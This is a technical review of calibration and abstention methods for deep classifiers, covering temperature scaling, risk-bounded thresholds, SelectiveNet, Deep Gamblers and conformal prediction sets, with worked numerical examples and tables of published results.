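The proposed explanation starts with the log loss, which training minimises. For one example, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first label is correct, the network gives that label a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. Doubling all three logits raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing the prediction. A large network can keep lowering its training loss in this way.

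On new examples, some of the confident predictions are wrong, and the log loss for those is high. It is 2.3 when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.10, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

Guo and colleagues tracked the test error and test log loss of a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100. Both dropped immediately when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The test log loss then rose, a sign of overfitting, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was learning to classify better "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

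An example with invented probabilities shows how this is possible. Suppose the network at first gets 71 of 100 test photographs right, giving the true label a probability of 0.85 each time, and 29 wrong, giving the true label 0.10. Its average log loss is 0.78. Later it gets 73 right, giving the true label 0.97, and 27 wrong, giving the true label 0.01. It makes two fewer errors, but its average log loss rises to 1.27.

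The researchers also calculated how much they would have to shrink the logits to correct the confidence at each stage of training. The amount rose throughout the run, which fits this account because it means the network was becoming more overconfident as it trained.

Overfitting may not fully explain the overconfidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes it as one possible reason, but cites theoretical results on logistic regression, a much simpler model, in which calibration doesn't steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

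### Four corrections

Guo and colleagues compared six ways to correct a trained network's scores: histogram binning, isotonic regression, a method that averages over many possible sets of bins, and three variants of Platt scaling. Each fits a correction on the calibration set without changing the network's weights.

**Histogram binning** replaces every score in a bin with the share of calibration examples in that bin that were positive. In the example of 100 predictions, if "positive" means that the prediction was right, every 0.95 becomes 0.85 and the ECE falls to zero. With many labels, the method treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem and then predicts the label with the highest corrected score. This can change the prediction, because the correction can tie two labels' scores or reverse their order. Histogram binning raised the error rate of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from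 22% to 48%.

**Matrix scaling** replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of offsets, one per label. Each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. For 100 labels, W has 10,000 entries and b has 100, but the CIFAR-100 calibration set has only 5,000 photographs. With twice as many adjustable numbers as examples, the fit picks up chance patterns in the sample. Matrix scaling raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49% and its error rate from 28% to 39%. For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, the method needs about a million numbers, and the fit never converged. It worked well on CIFAR-10, where it needs only 110. Mattei and Loureiro cite later studies in which carefully regularised versions compete with temperature scaling.

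**Vector scaling** restricts W to a diagonal matrix. Each label gets its own multiplier and offset, which makes 200 parameters for 100 labels. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so the result was essentially the same as temperature scaling, which uses one multiplier for all labels.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature:

score of label k = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

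For the logits 4, 2 and 1, it gives the following scores.

| Temperature | Scaled logits | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 |

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Higher temperatures move the scores towards an equal split, and temperatures near zero move the top score towards 1. A user who has the scores but not the logits can get the same result by raising each score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

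### Fitting the temperature

The best temperature is the one with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Suppose a calibration set has 100 examples, each with a logit of 2 for the predicted label and 0 for the only other label, so the confidence is always 0.88. If 73 of the predictions are right, the best temperature is about 2, because that lowers the confidence to 0.73.

Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the classifier gets at least one calibration example wrong. If it gets none wrong, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, so the best temperature is zero and every prediction gets a confidence of 100%. This can easily happen when a very accurate classifier has a small calibration set, and the correction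 then makes overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or regularising the fit slightly.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same multiplier to test whether a set of forecasts was calibrated. Cox took a multiplier below 1, which corresponds to a temperature above 1, to mean that the probabilities "vary too much". The method is now part of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

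### Results

The table gives part of the results from Guo and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the last five columns are ECEs.

| Dataset and network | Error | No correction | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
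| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | no fit | 4.36 |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 1.98 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups, averaging network | 20.06 | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 |
| Reuters, averaging network | 2.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

Fitting a single number removed more than nine-tenths of the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 and about two-thirds of it on ImageNet. The researchers concluded from this, and from the nearly equal multipliers in vector scaling, that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that the networks were overconfident in much the same way for every label. None of the ten datasets is as imbalanced as a stream of DNA orders, so the finding may not extend to a class that makes up a tiny share of the data.

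"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" slightly overstates its result. It describes temperature scaling as better than all the other methods on the image tasks, but in its reported figures temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments. In the other five, another method was slightly better, by at most 0.6 percentage points. On the four text tasks, temperature scaling was never the best, and on Reuters it made the ECE slightly worse. The ECE on Reuters was already below 1%, and the researchers suggested that differences that small could come from the choice of bins or the particular split of the data.

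Temperature scaling failed more clearly a year later, when Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues trained a different network on 20 Newsgroups in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*. Temperature scaling lowered the network's ECE only from 16.5% to 15.8%, and changed it from overconfident to underconfident.

### What temperature scaling leaves alone

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. Vector scaling can change the predicted label. For example, multiplying the first logit by 1 and the second by 2 turns (3, 2) into (3, 4), which reverses the prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form Wz + b that never changes a predicted label, apart from variants that also add the same amount to every logit,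 which the softmax ignores. A more flexible correction with this property must therefore be nonlinear, for example by using a temperature that depends on the input.

Abstention also depends on the ranking of different inputs. With two labels, temperature scaling leaves that alone too. If d is the gap between the larger and the smaller logit, the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)),

and a larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature.

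With three labels the ranking can flip, as it did for two photographs earlier. Two sets of logits show why.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The first input has one close rival to the top label, and the second has two that are further behind. With the top label's exponential scaled to 1, the rivals' exponentials at T = 1 add up to 0.37 for the first input and 0.27 for the second, so the second gets the higher confidence. At T = 3 they add up to 0.73 and 1.03, so the first does. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.44. Raising the temperature shrinks the differences between logits, which makes the number of rivals matter more relative to how far behind they are. A classifier that could answer only one of the two inputs would choose the second at T = 1 and the first at T = 3.

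Researchers still overlook this. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) states that temperature scaling preserves the ranking and so has no effect on abstention, which is true only with two labels. It is less clear how much the flips matter in practice. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling consistently improved the ranking, which they measured as the probability that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot accept that the ranking improves but consider the improvement inherently limited, in line with their tests on CIFAR-100. The number of labels may explain part of the disagreement, since the top label can have many more rivals among 1,000 labels than among 100.

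Histogram binning is a worse choice for abstention. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that it made the ranking worse, because it gives all the predictions in a bin the same score, leaving perhaps ten distinct scores.

### Overconfidence and a threshold of 0.9

Suppose a user trusts the scores and applies Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1, so the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, the classifier answers the 60 scored at 0.95. The user expects three errors and gets nine. With 40 abstentions at 0.1 each, the total penalty is 13, which is more than the 10 for abstaining on every prediction.

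If there are only two labels and the calibration set has the same proportions, the best temperature is about 1.64. It lowers the scores of 0.95 to 0.86 and the scores of 0.65 to 0.59. No score reaches 0.9 any more, so the classifier abstains every time and the cost falls to 10. The ECE falls only from 0.06 to about 0.03, because the scores of 0.65 were already right and a single temperature can't lower the scores of 0.95 without lowering them too.

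Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on real networks with a stricter threshold of 0.99. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, 89% of the test photographs passed the threshold, and 97.65% of those predictions were correct. On 10,000 photographs, that is about 209 errors in 8,900 answers, more than twice as many as a user who trusted the threshold would have allowed for. After temperature scaling, 40% passed, with an accuracy of 99.57%, or about 17 errors in 4,000 answers. For their network on 20 Newsgroups, 61% of the articles passed before temperature scaling, with about 8% of those predictions wrong, and none passed afterward.

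They regarded this loss of confident answers as a defect of temperature scaling, which lowers justified and unjustified confidence alike. They instead added a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. The ResNet they trained this way answered 72% of the CIFAR-10 photographs at the same threshold with 99.69% accuracy, or about 22 errors in 7,200 answers. This suggests that the new network also ranked its predictions better.

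The comparison slightly understates how well temperature scaling can do. Its answers above the threshold were already more than 99% correct, so a user who needed only 99% accuracy on average could have lowered the threshold and classified more photographs.

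## Deep networks that abstain, 2017 to 2020

A user who doesn't trust a network's scores as probabilities can still choose an abstention threshold by counting errors on a calibration set. But someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that yields the most answers at a 1% error rate will tend to pick a threshold where the calibration examples happened to be easy. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), a threshold search that accounts for this and works with any trained classifier and any confidence score.

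### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The user supplies m labelled calibration examples, a target error rate, and δ, the probability of failure they will accept.

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle example. Count the examples at or above the threshold (n) and the errors among them (e).
3. From n and e, compute an upper bound b on the selective risk, allowing a failure probability of δ/k. Here k is log₂ m rounded up, which is the number of steps in the search.
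4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the examples still in play on that side. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

Each step halves the remaining range, so a search over 5,000 examples takes 13 steps. The guarantee applies to the bound that the search returns, which can be far from the target if the scores rank the inputs very badly.

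The bound in step 3 comes from a result that Gascuel and Caraux published in 1992. For a single threshold, it is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j = 0, 1, …, e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n independent answers when the true error rate is b. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would be rarer than δ.

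Suppose the classifier makes 5 errors on 1,000 accepted examples, and δ = 0.001. The observed error rate is 0.5% and the bound is about 1.6%. If the true error rate were 1.6%, we would expect 16 errors and see five or fewer in about one in a thousand calibration sets. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, gives a bound of 6.4% for the same data. Even with no errors on 1,000 accepted examples, the bound is 0.7%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 6,900 accepted examples without an error.

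These figures are for one threshold chosen in advance. SGR tests k thresholds, and if each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. With k = 13, the bound for 5 errors in 1,000 rises from 1.6% to 2.0%.

The published proof is a sketch. It treats each threshold as fixed beforehand, although the search picks each one after seeing the errors at the previous one. A more cautious user could divide δ by the number of thresholds the search could try, which is up to 5,000 here. That raises the bound to about 2.7%.

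### Two confidence scores

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR's two candidate scores on image networks. The first, softmax response, is the largest softmax value, which the earlier examples used as the confidence score. They knew of no rigorous explanation for why softmax response works.

The second was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on when the network makes predictions. The same photograph then gets a different score on each pass, and the variance of the predicted label's score measures the network's uncertainty. If "cat" scores between 0.78 and 0.82 on every pass for one photograph, but between 0.4 and 1.0 for another, the first gets the higher confidence. Geifman's *Uncertainty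 and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks* describes the method with 100 passes and half the units switched off each time.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout gave almost identical risk–coverage curves. On ImageNet, softmax response was much better, with an error rate of 10% at an answer rate of 60%, compared with more than 20% for Monte Carlo dropout. Softmax response also needs only one pass through the network, so Geifman and El-Yaniv used it for the rest of their experiments.

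### What the guarantees cost in answers

They ran SGR with δ = 0.001 on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, and on a 50-layer ResNet. For each dataset, they chose the threshold on half of the held-out photographs and tested it on the other half. For ImageNet they also measured top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring labels.

| Task and network | Target error | Answered in test | Test error |
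|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet top-5, VGG-16 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.79% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

The headline result, in the last row, was a top-5 error of 2% with almost 60% of the photographs answered. But when the 2% target was for top-1 error, which matters to a user who needs one correct label, the same ResNet answered only about a quarter of the photographs.

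All of these limits apply to the average error across all classes. A screen for rare hazards would need separate control of false positives and false negatives, which Geifman and El-Yaniv left to future work.

### The published CIFAR-10 bound looks too low

For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted 78.22% of about 5,000 calibration photographs, with an error rate of 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,911 answers. The published bound is 0.99%, but this report calculates that the formula gives about 1.3% at δ = 0.001, or about 1.5% after dividing δ by the 13 search steps. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample of this size would contain 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time. The data therefore support the published bound with roughly 88% confidence, not the 99.9% that δ = 0.001 requires.

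The figures are the same in the first version of the paper and in the revision of June 2017. The code that Geifman and El-Yaniv released doesn't explain the difference, because it applies the formula as described, including the division. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain it either, because a bound of 0.99% would take more than 20,000 accepted photographs and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000. The discrepancy is smaller for the headline ImageNet result, where the same arithmetic gives a bound of 2.2% to 2.3% and the paper reports 2.00%.

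The thresholds kept the test error below the target in each case. A user who wanted 99.9% confidence that the error rate was at most 1% would have received fewer answers.

### SelectiveNet

SGR takes the trained network as given. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought the hardest open question was how to train the classifier and its selection function together, and they attempted this two years later in *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019). They compare the idea to an exam in which students answer any five of ten questions. A student who knows this in advance can study the five easiest topics well, while one who studies all ten has less time for each.

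SelectiveNet has a shared body, for which they used VGG-16, and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head gives the class scores. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, where higher means that the network should answer. The auxiliary head also gives class scores, but only during training. For a target answer rate c, the selective part of the loss is

selective loss = Σ ℓᵢ·gᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ · max(0, c − ḡ)²

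Here ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on example i, gᵢ is the selection score for that example, and ḡ is the average selection score. The first term is the selective risk, with a graded decision instead of a yes-or-no one. The second term penalizes answering too few inputs.

For example, if two photographs have losses of 0.1 and 2.0 and both have a selection score of 1, the first term is 1.05. Lowering the second score to 0.1 reduces the first term to 0.27 and the average selection score to 0.55. Without a penalty, the network would therefore learn to reject everything difficult. With a target answer rate of 80% and λ = 32, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used, the penalty is 32 × 0.25² = 2.0, so the total is higher than before. With a target of 50% there is no penalty, and rejecting the second photograph lowers the total.

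The auxiliary head deals with a different problem. Early in training, the network hasn't yet learned which photographs are hard. If it learned only from the ones it accepted, it could settle on the wrong subset and overfit to it. The auxiliary head therefore learns from every example with an ordinary loss, and the total is

loss = α · selective loss + (1 − α) · auxiliary loss, with α = 0.5.

The answer rate on new photographs still missed the target. A network trained on CIFAR-10 to answer 70% answered 77%, and one trained to answer 95% answered 91%. Softmax thresholds chosen on the training data did worse, with an answer rate of 60% for a target of 70%. The user can correct this by resetting the threshold so that the desired share of held-out photographs scores above it. This needs no labels, because the answer rate doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. With 5,000 photographs,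 there is a 99.9% probability that the true answer rate will be within 2.8 percentage points of the target. The error rate has no such guarantee unless the user also runs SGR.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported error rates on answered images that were 9% to 24% lower than with softmax response at the same answer rate. At an answer rate of 70%, the error rate fell from 0.42% to 0.32% (from about 29 errors to 22 in 7,000 answers). The largest gain was on photographs of cats and dogs, where the error rate fell from 0.68% to 0.35% at an answer rate of 80%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the error rate did not improve at an answer rate of 95%.

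The softmax error rate of 0.42% at 70% answered would mean about 15 errors in 3,500 accepted calibration photographs, for which the SGR bound is about 1.0%. So the 2017 guarantee, set at 1% on CIFAR-10, would probably have allowed an answer rate near 70%, rather than 78%.

SelectiveNet requires a separate training run for each answer rate, which takes a lot of computation if a user wants several. The separate runs may not be necessary. Geifman and El-Yaniv took networks trained for one answer rate and reset their thresholds for another. At 80% answered, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79%, slightly lower than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. Resetting the threshold worked less well when the two rates were further apart. At 70% answered, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the one trained for 70%.

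The method can also abstain when the task is to predict a number, where there is no softmax score to threshold. On a small dataset of concrete strength, it reduced the squared error by 4% to 17% compared with Monte Carlo dropout, at answer rates from 50% to 90%. (The paper's text gives the gain as 27% to 30%, but those figures are squared errors from its results table.) *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) extended the design to networks that predict a range, with one selection head for ranges that miss the true value and another for poor estimates within the range.

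### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, found a way to train one network for all answer rates, without extra heads. They added abstention as one more class, so a network with ten labels has eleven outputs, and changed the loss to

loss = −ln(p_y + p₀/o)

where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true label, p₀ is the probability it gives to abstention, and o is a number the user chooses, called the payoff.

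The formula comes from betting on horses. A gambler bets a share of their money on each horse and keeps a share p₀ in reserve. If horse y wins, it pays o for every 1 staked, so the gambler ends the race with o·p_y + p₀ times their starting money, where p_y is the share bet on y. Minimising the loss maximises the average logarithm of this multiple, which determines how fast the money grows over many races.

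Suppose there are two labels and the payoff o is 1.5. If the more likely label has a true probability q, the best stake on it is (1.5q − 1)/0.5, or nothing if that is negative. The gambler stakes 70% of their money at q = 0.9, 10% at q = 0.7, and nothing at q = 0.6. In general, the gambler starts to bet when the largest probability exceeds 1/o. The payoff therefore plays a similar role to the abstention penalty c in Chow's rule, with c = 1 − 1/o. Liu and colleagues proved that the payoff must lie between 1 and the number of labels, because the gambler should never bet if it is lower and should always bet all their money if it is higher.

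After training, Liu and colleagues rank inputs by p₀ and choose a threshold on held-out data to get the answer rate they want. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead gives a fixed rule of answering when o times the largest class probability exceeds p₀. Under this rule, an ideal network in the two-label example would answer only when q is above 0.8.

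Small payoffs make training difficult. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 sometimes learned to abstain on everything, so Liu and colleagues trained them with the ordinary log loss for the first 100 epochs. Even so, a payoff of 2.2 did best overall on the validation data.

With that payoff, the error rate on CIFAR-10 when 95% of inputs were answered was 3.49%, compared with 4.16% for SelectiveNet. At 70%, SelectiveNet had the lower error rate, 0.32% against 0.43%. Liu and colleagues took the SelectiveNet figures from the earlier study and acknowledged that the networks also differed in accuracy before any abstention. Their error bars come from networks with neighbouring payoffs rather than from repeated training with the same one, so the bars don't directly measure variation between runs.

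### Self-adaptive training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, started from the problem of wrong labels in the training data. Large networks can memorise such labels, but early in training their predictions are often more accurate than the labels. Huang and colleagues therefore let the predictions gradually revise the training targets. For the first 60 epochs, each example's target t is its given label. After that, every epoch updates it:

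new t = 0.9 × old t + 0.1 × p

where p is the network's current list of class probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a cat carries the label "dog", and the network keeps giving "dog" a probability of 0.1. The target for "dog" falls from 1 to 0.41 after ten updates and to 0.21 after twenty. The general version of the method also gives less weight to examples whose targets are spread over several labels.

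For abstention they added an extra class, as in Deep Gamblers, and used the revised targets to decide which examples should teach the network to abstain. If t is the current target for an example's given label, the loss is

loss = −[t · ln(p_y) + (1 − t) · ln(p₀)]

When t is 1, this is the ordinary log loss. When t is 0.4, the loss is lowest if the network gives a probability of 0.4 to the label and 0.6 to abstention. The user doesn't have to choose a payoff or a target answer rate for training. But a low t shows only that the network's predictions don't match the label. The label may be wrong, the photograph may be ambiguous, or the network may not have learned a rare kind of example.

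Huang and colleagues claimed relative improvements of up to 50% over the best earlier results on two datasets, but the gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. An extended version of their paper, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), compares the percentage error rates of all five methods.

| Answer rate | Monte Carlo dropout | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
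| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.58 | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.92 | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

When answering 90% of inputs, self-adaptive training would make about 174 errors in 9,000 answers, compared with 260 for softmax response. Its advantage over the better of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers is between 3% and 12%, and when 95% of inputs are answered, the difference is within the reported margin of error.

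The two newest methods make fewer errors even when they answer everything, so part of the improvement doesn't come from abstention. Rejecting a tenth of the photographs reduces the error rate to 43% of its starting value for softmax response on an ordinary network, 36% for both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, and 32% for self-adaptive training. At that answer rate, the whole advantage of Deep Gamblers over SelectiveNet therefore comes from a more accurate classifier. The table doesn't show how softmax response would do on networks trained with the new methods, a comparison that later researchers made.

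## Prediction sets for deep classifiers, 2019 to 2026

Split conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of its prediction sets but doesn't limit their size, and a set of 90 possible labels is hardly more useful than an abstention. Much of the work since 2019 has therefore focused on the nonconformity score, which determines how large the sets are and on which inputs they miss the true label.

### Three scores for one photograph

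Suppose a network chooses among five labels and gives one photograph the softmax scores in the second column below. The remaining columns give each label's nonconformity score under three methods, LAC, APS and RAPS. The thresholds are invented stand-ins for the values that a calibration set would produce for a 90% target.

| Label | Softmax | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
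| cat | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| dog | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| wolf | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| rabbit | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Threshold | | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Set | | {fox, cat} | {fox, cat, dog} | {fox, cat} |

The LAC score of a label is one minus its softmax score. The name comes from a 2019 paper by Mauricio Sadinle, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman on "least ambiguous" classifiers. Dabah and Tirer (2024) note in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* that LAC gives the smallest average set size for its coverage if the softmax scores are true probabilities. Each label added to a set increases its size by one and raises the coverage by that label's probability, so the best policy is to add the most probable labels first, across all photographs. A single cut-off on the softmax score does this.

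Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020. A label's APS score is its own softmax score plus those of all the labels ranked above it, so "dog", ranked third, gets 0.50 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.88. APS uses the calibration set to find the total softmax score needed for 90% coverage. Simply listing labels until their scores add up to 0.90 covers too few true labels if the network is overconfident. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network whose sets must hold 93% of the softmax score to cover 90% of the held-out examples.

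The published version also multiplies the label's own softmax score by a random number u between 0 and 1 before adding it. "Wolf" then scores 0.88 + 0.08u, which is below 0.93 whenever u is below 0.625. If the softmax scores were true probabilities, the set for this photograph would contain the true label with probability 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.625 = 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.93 for every other photograph, easy or hard, which is the main attraction of APS.

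LAC returns an empty set when no label stands out, whereas APS can return one when the classifier is very confident. The earlier photograph with scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 got an empty set from LAC, but APS with a threshold of 0.93 gives it two or three labels. At the same threshold, a photograph scored at 0.99 for "cat" gets an empty set from APS about 6% of the time, when 0.99u is above 0.93. A user can replace any empty set with the top label, which can only raise the coverage.

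Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the same 2020 paper, add a penalty λ for each place that a label falls below a chosen rank. The table uses λ = 0.1 and does not penalise the first two ranks, so the penalty is 0.1 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "rabbit".

### Why APS sets grow so large on ImageNet

The penalty makes little difference with five labels, but it matters more with ImageNet's 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on nine ImageNet networks, using 20,000 photographs for calibration and 20,000 for testing. Here are the average set sizes for three of the networks at a 90% target. "Fixed size" means giving every photograph the same number of top labels, except that some photographs, chosen at random, get one fewer so that the method hits the target exactly.

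| Network | Accuracy | Fixed size | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

APS did far worse than a method that ignores the difficulty of the photograph. The cause is the long tail of unlikely labels. Suppose the top five labels have a total softmax score of 0.85 and the other 995 share the remaining 0.15, or about 0.00015 each. APS then has to add about 530 labels to reach a threshold of 0.93. The order of labels that far down the list is mostly chance, so a true label in the tail may be anywhere in it. If enough calibration examples have true labels there, the threshold rises until the sets reach deep into the tail.

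A RAPS penalty of 0.01 per place would stop the same list after about seven more labels if the threshold stayed at 0.93, though in practice the calibration set gives a new threshold. The sets miss true labels in the tail because those labels get very high scores, but this does not harm coverage as long as they make up less than 10% of the examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that with a strong enough penalty, a RAPS set is never larger than the smallest fixed size that reaches the target coverage.

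The exact softmax scores may matter very little. In *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024) replaced every softmax score in APS with the same constant, so that only each label's rank counted, and the average set for the Inception network shrank from 88 labels to 6. But nearly all the sets then have the same size. For example, if the true label is among the top two for 88% of photographs and among the top three for 92%, the method reaches 90% coverage by giving two labels to a random half of the photographs and three to the rest. Huang and colleagues therefore restored the largest softmax score, so that confident predictions get smaller sets. Averaged over their ImageNet networks, the sets had 2.98 labels, compared with 3.29 for RAPS and 20.95 for APS.

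Both RAPS and this newer score have a penalty to tune. Huang and colleagues tuned it on a fifth of their held-out data and calibrated the threshold on the rest, because choosing both on the same examples would break the exchangeability that the coverage proof assumes.

LAC has nothing to tune and produces even smaller sets. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, Dabah and Tirer measured average set sizes of 1.95 labels for LAC, 2.71 for RAPS and 6.34 for APS. The argument for the more complicated RAPS and APS scores therefore depends on how their misses (sets that omit the true label) are distributed.

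### Marginal, class-conditional and per-input coverage

A 90% coverage guarantee can mean three things:

marginal: P(Y is in the set) ≥ 0.9

class-conditional: P(Y is in the set | Y = y) ≥ 0.9 for every label y

per-input: P(Y is in the set | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every input x

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, so coverage of individual classes can be much lower. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, on ImageNet with a 90% target. In the worst class, the prediction sets contained the true label only 43% of the time with LAC, 42% with RAPS and 56% with APS. Chance alone would put the lowest of 1,000 class coverages somewhat below 90%, but probably not this far below.

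The standard remedy is a separate threshold for each class. The user groups the calibration examples by true label and computes a threshold from each group. A prediction set then includes label y if the score for y is at or below the threshold for y. Suppose calibration photographs of wolves tend to get low softmax probabilities for "wolf", so that the LAC threshold for wolves is 0.94 while the others stay at 0.80. In the five-label example, "wolf" has a LAC score of 0.92, so it now joins the set, which becomes {fox, cat, wolf}. The usual proof applies within each class, since a new photograph of a wolf is exchangeable with the calibration photographs of wolves. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues published this idea in 2003 and called it Mondrian conformal prediction, because it divides the data into blocks.

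The division uses up data quickly. With 20,000 calibration photographs, ImageNet has about 20 per class. The threshold for each class is then the 19th smallest of 20 scores, and the class's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of six percentage points. A 99% target needs at least 99 examples of every class. In 2023 Tiffany Ding and colleagues proposed pooling classes whose scores have similar distributions, which saves data but makes the guarantee for each class approximate.

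Per-input coverage can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the data, unless the prediction sets are allowed to include most of the labels. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman proved a related result in 2014. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, and take one photograph x and any label, such as "teapot". Consider a second distribution that differs from the true one only in a tiny region around x, where every photograph shows a teapot. If the region is small enough, the training and calibration data almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method produces the same sets under both distributions. The guarantee requires the set for x to include "teapot" at least 90% of the time under the second distribution, so it must also do so under the true one. This holds for every label, so with 1,000 labels the set for x contains at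 least 900 on average. The argument fails if the same input keeps recurring, because a user could then calibrate on that input alone.

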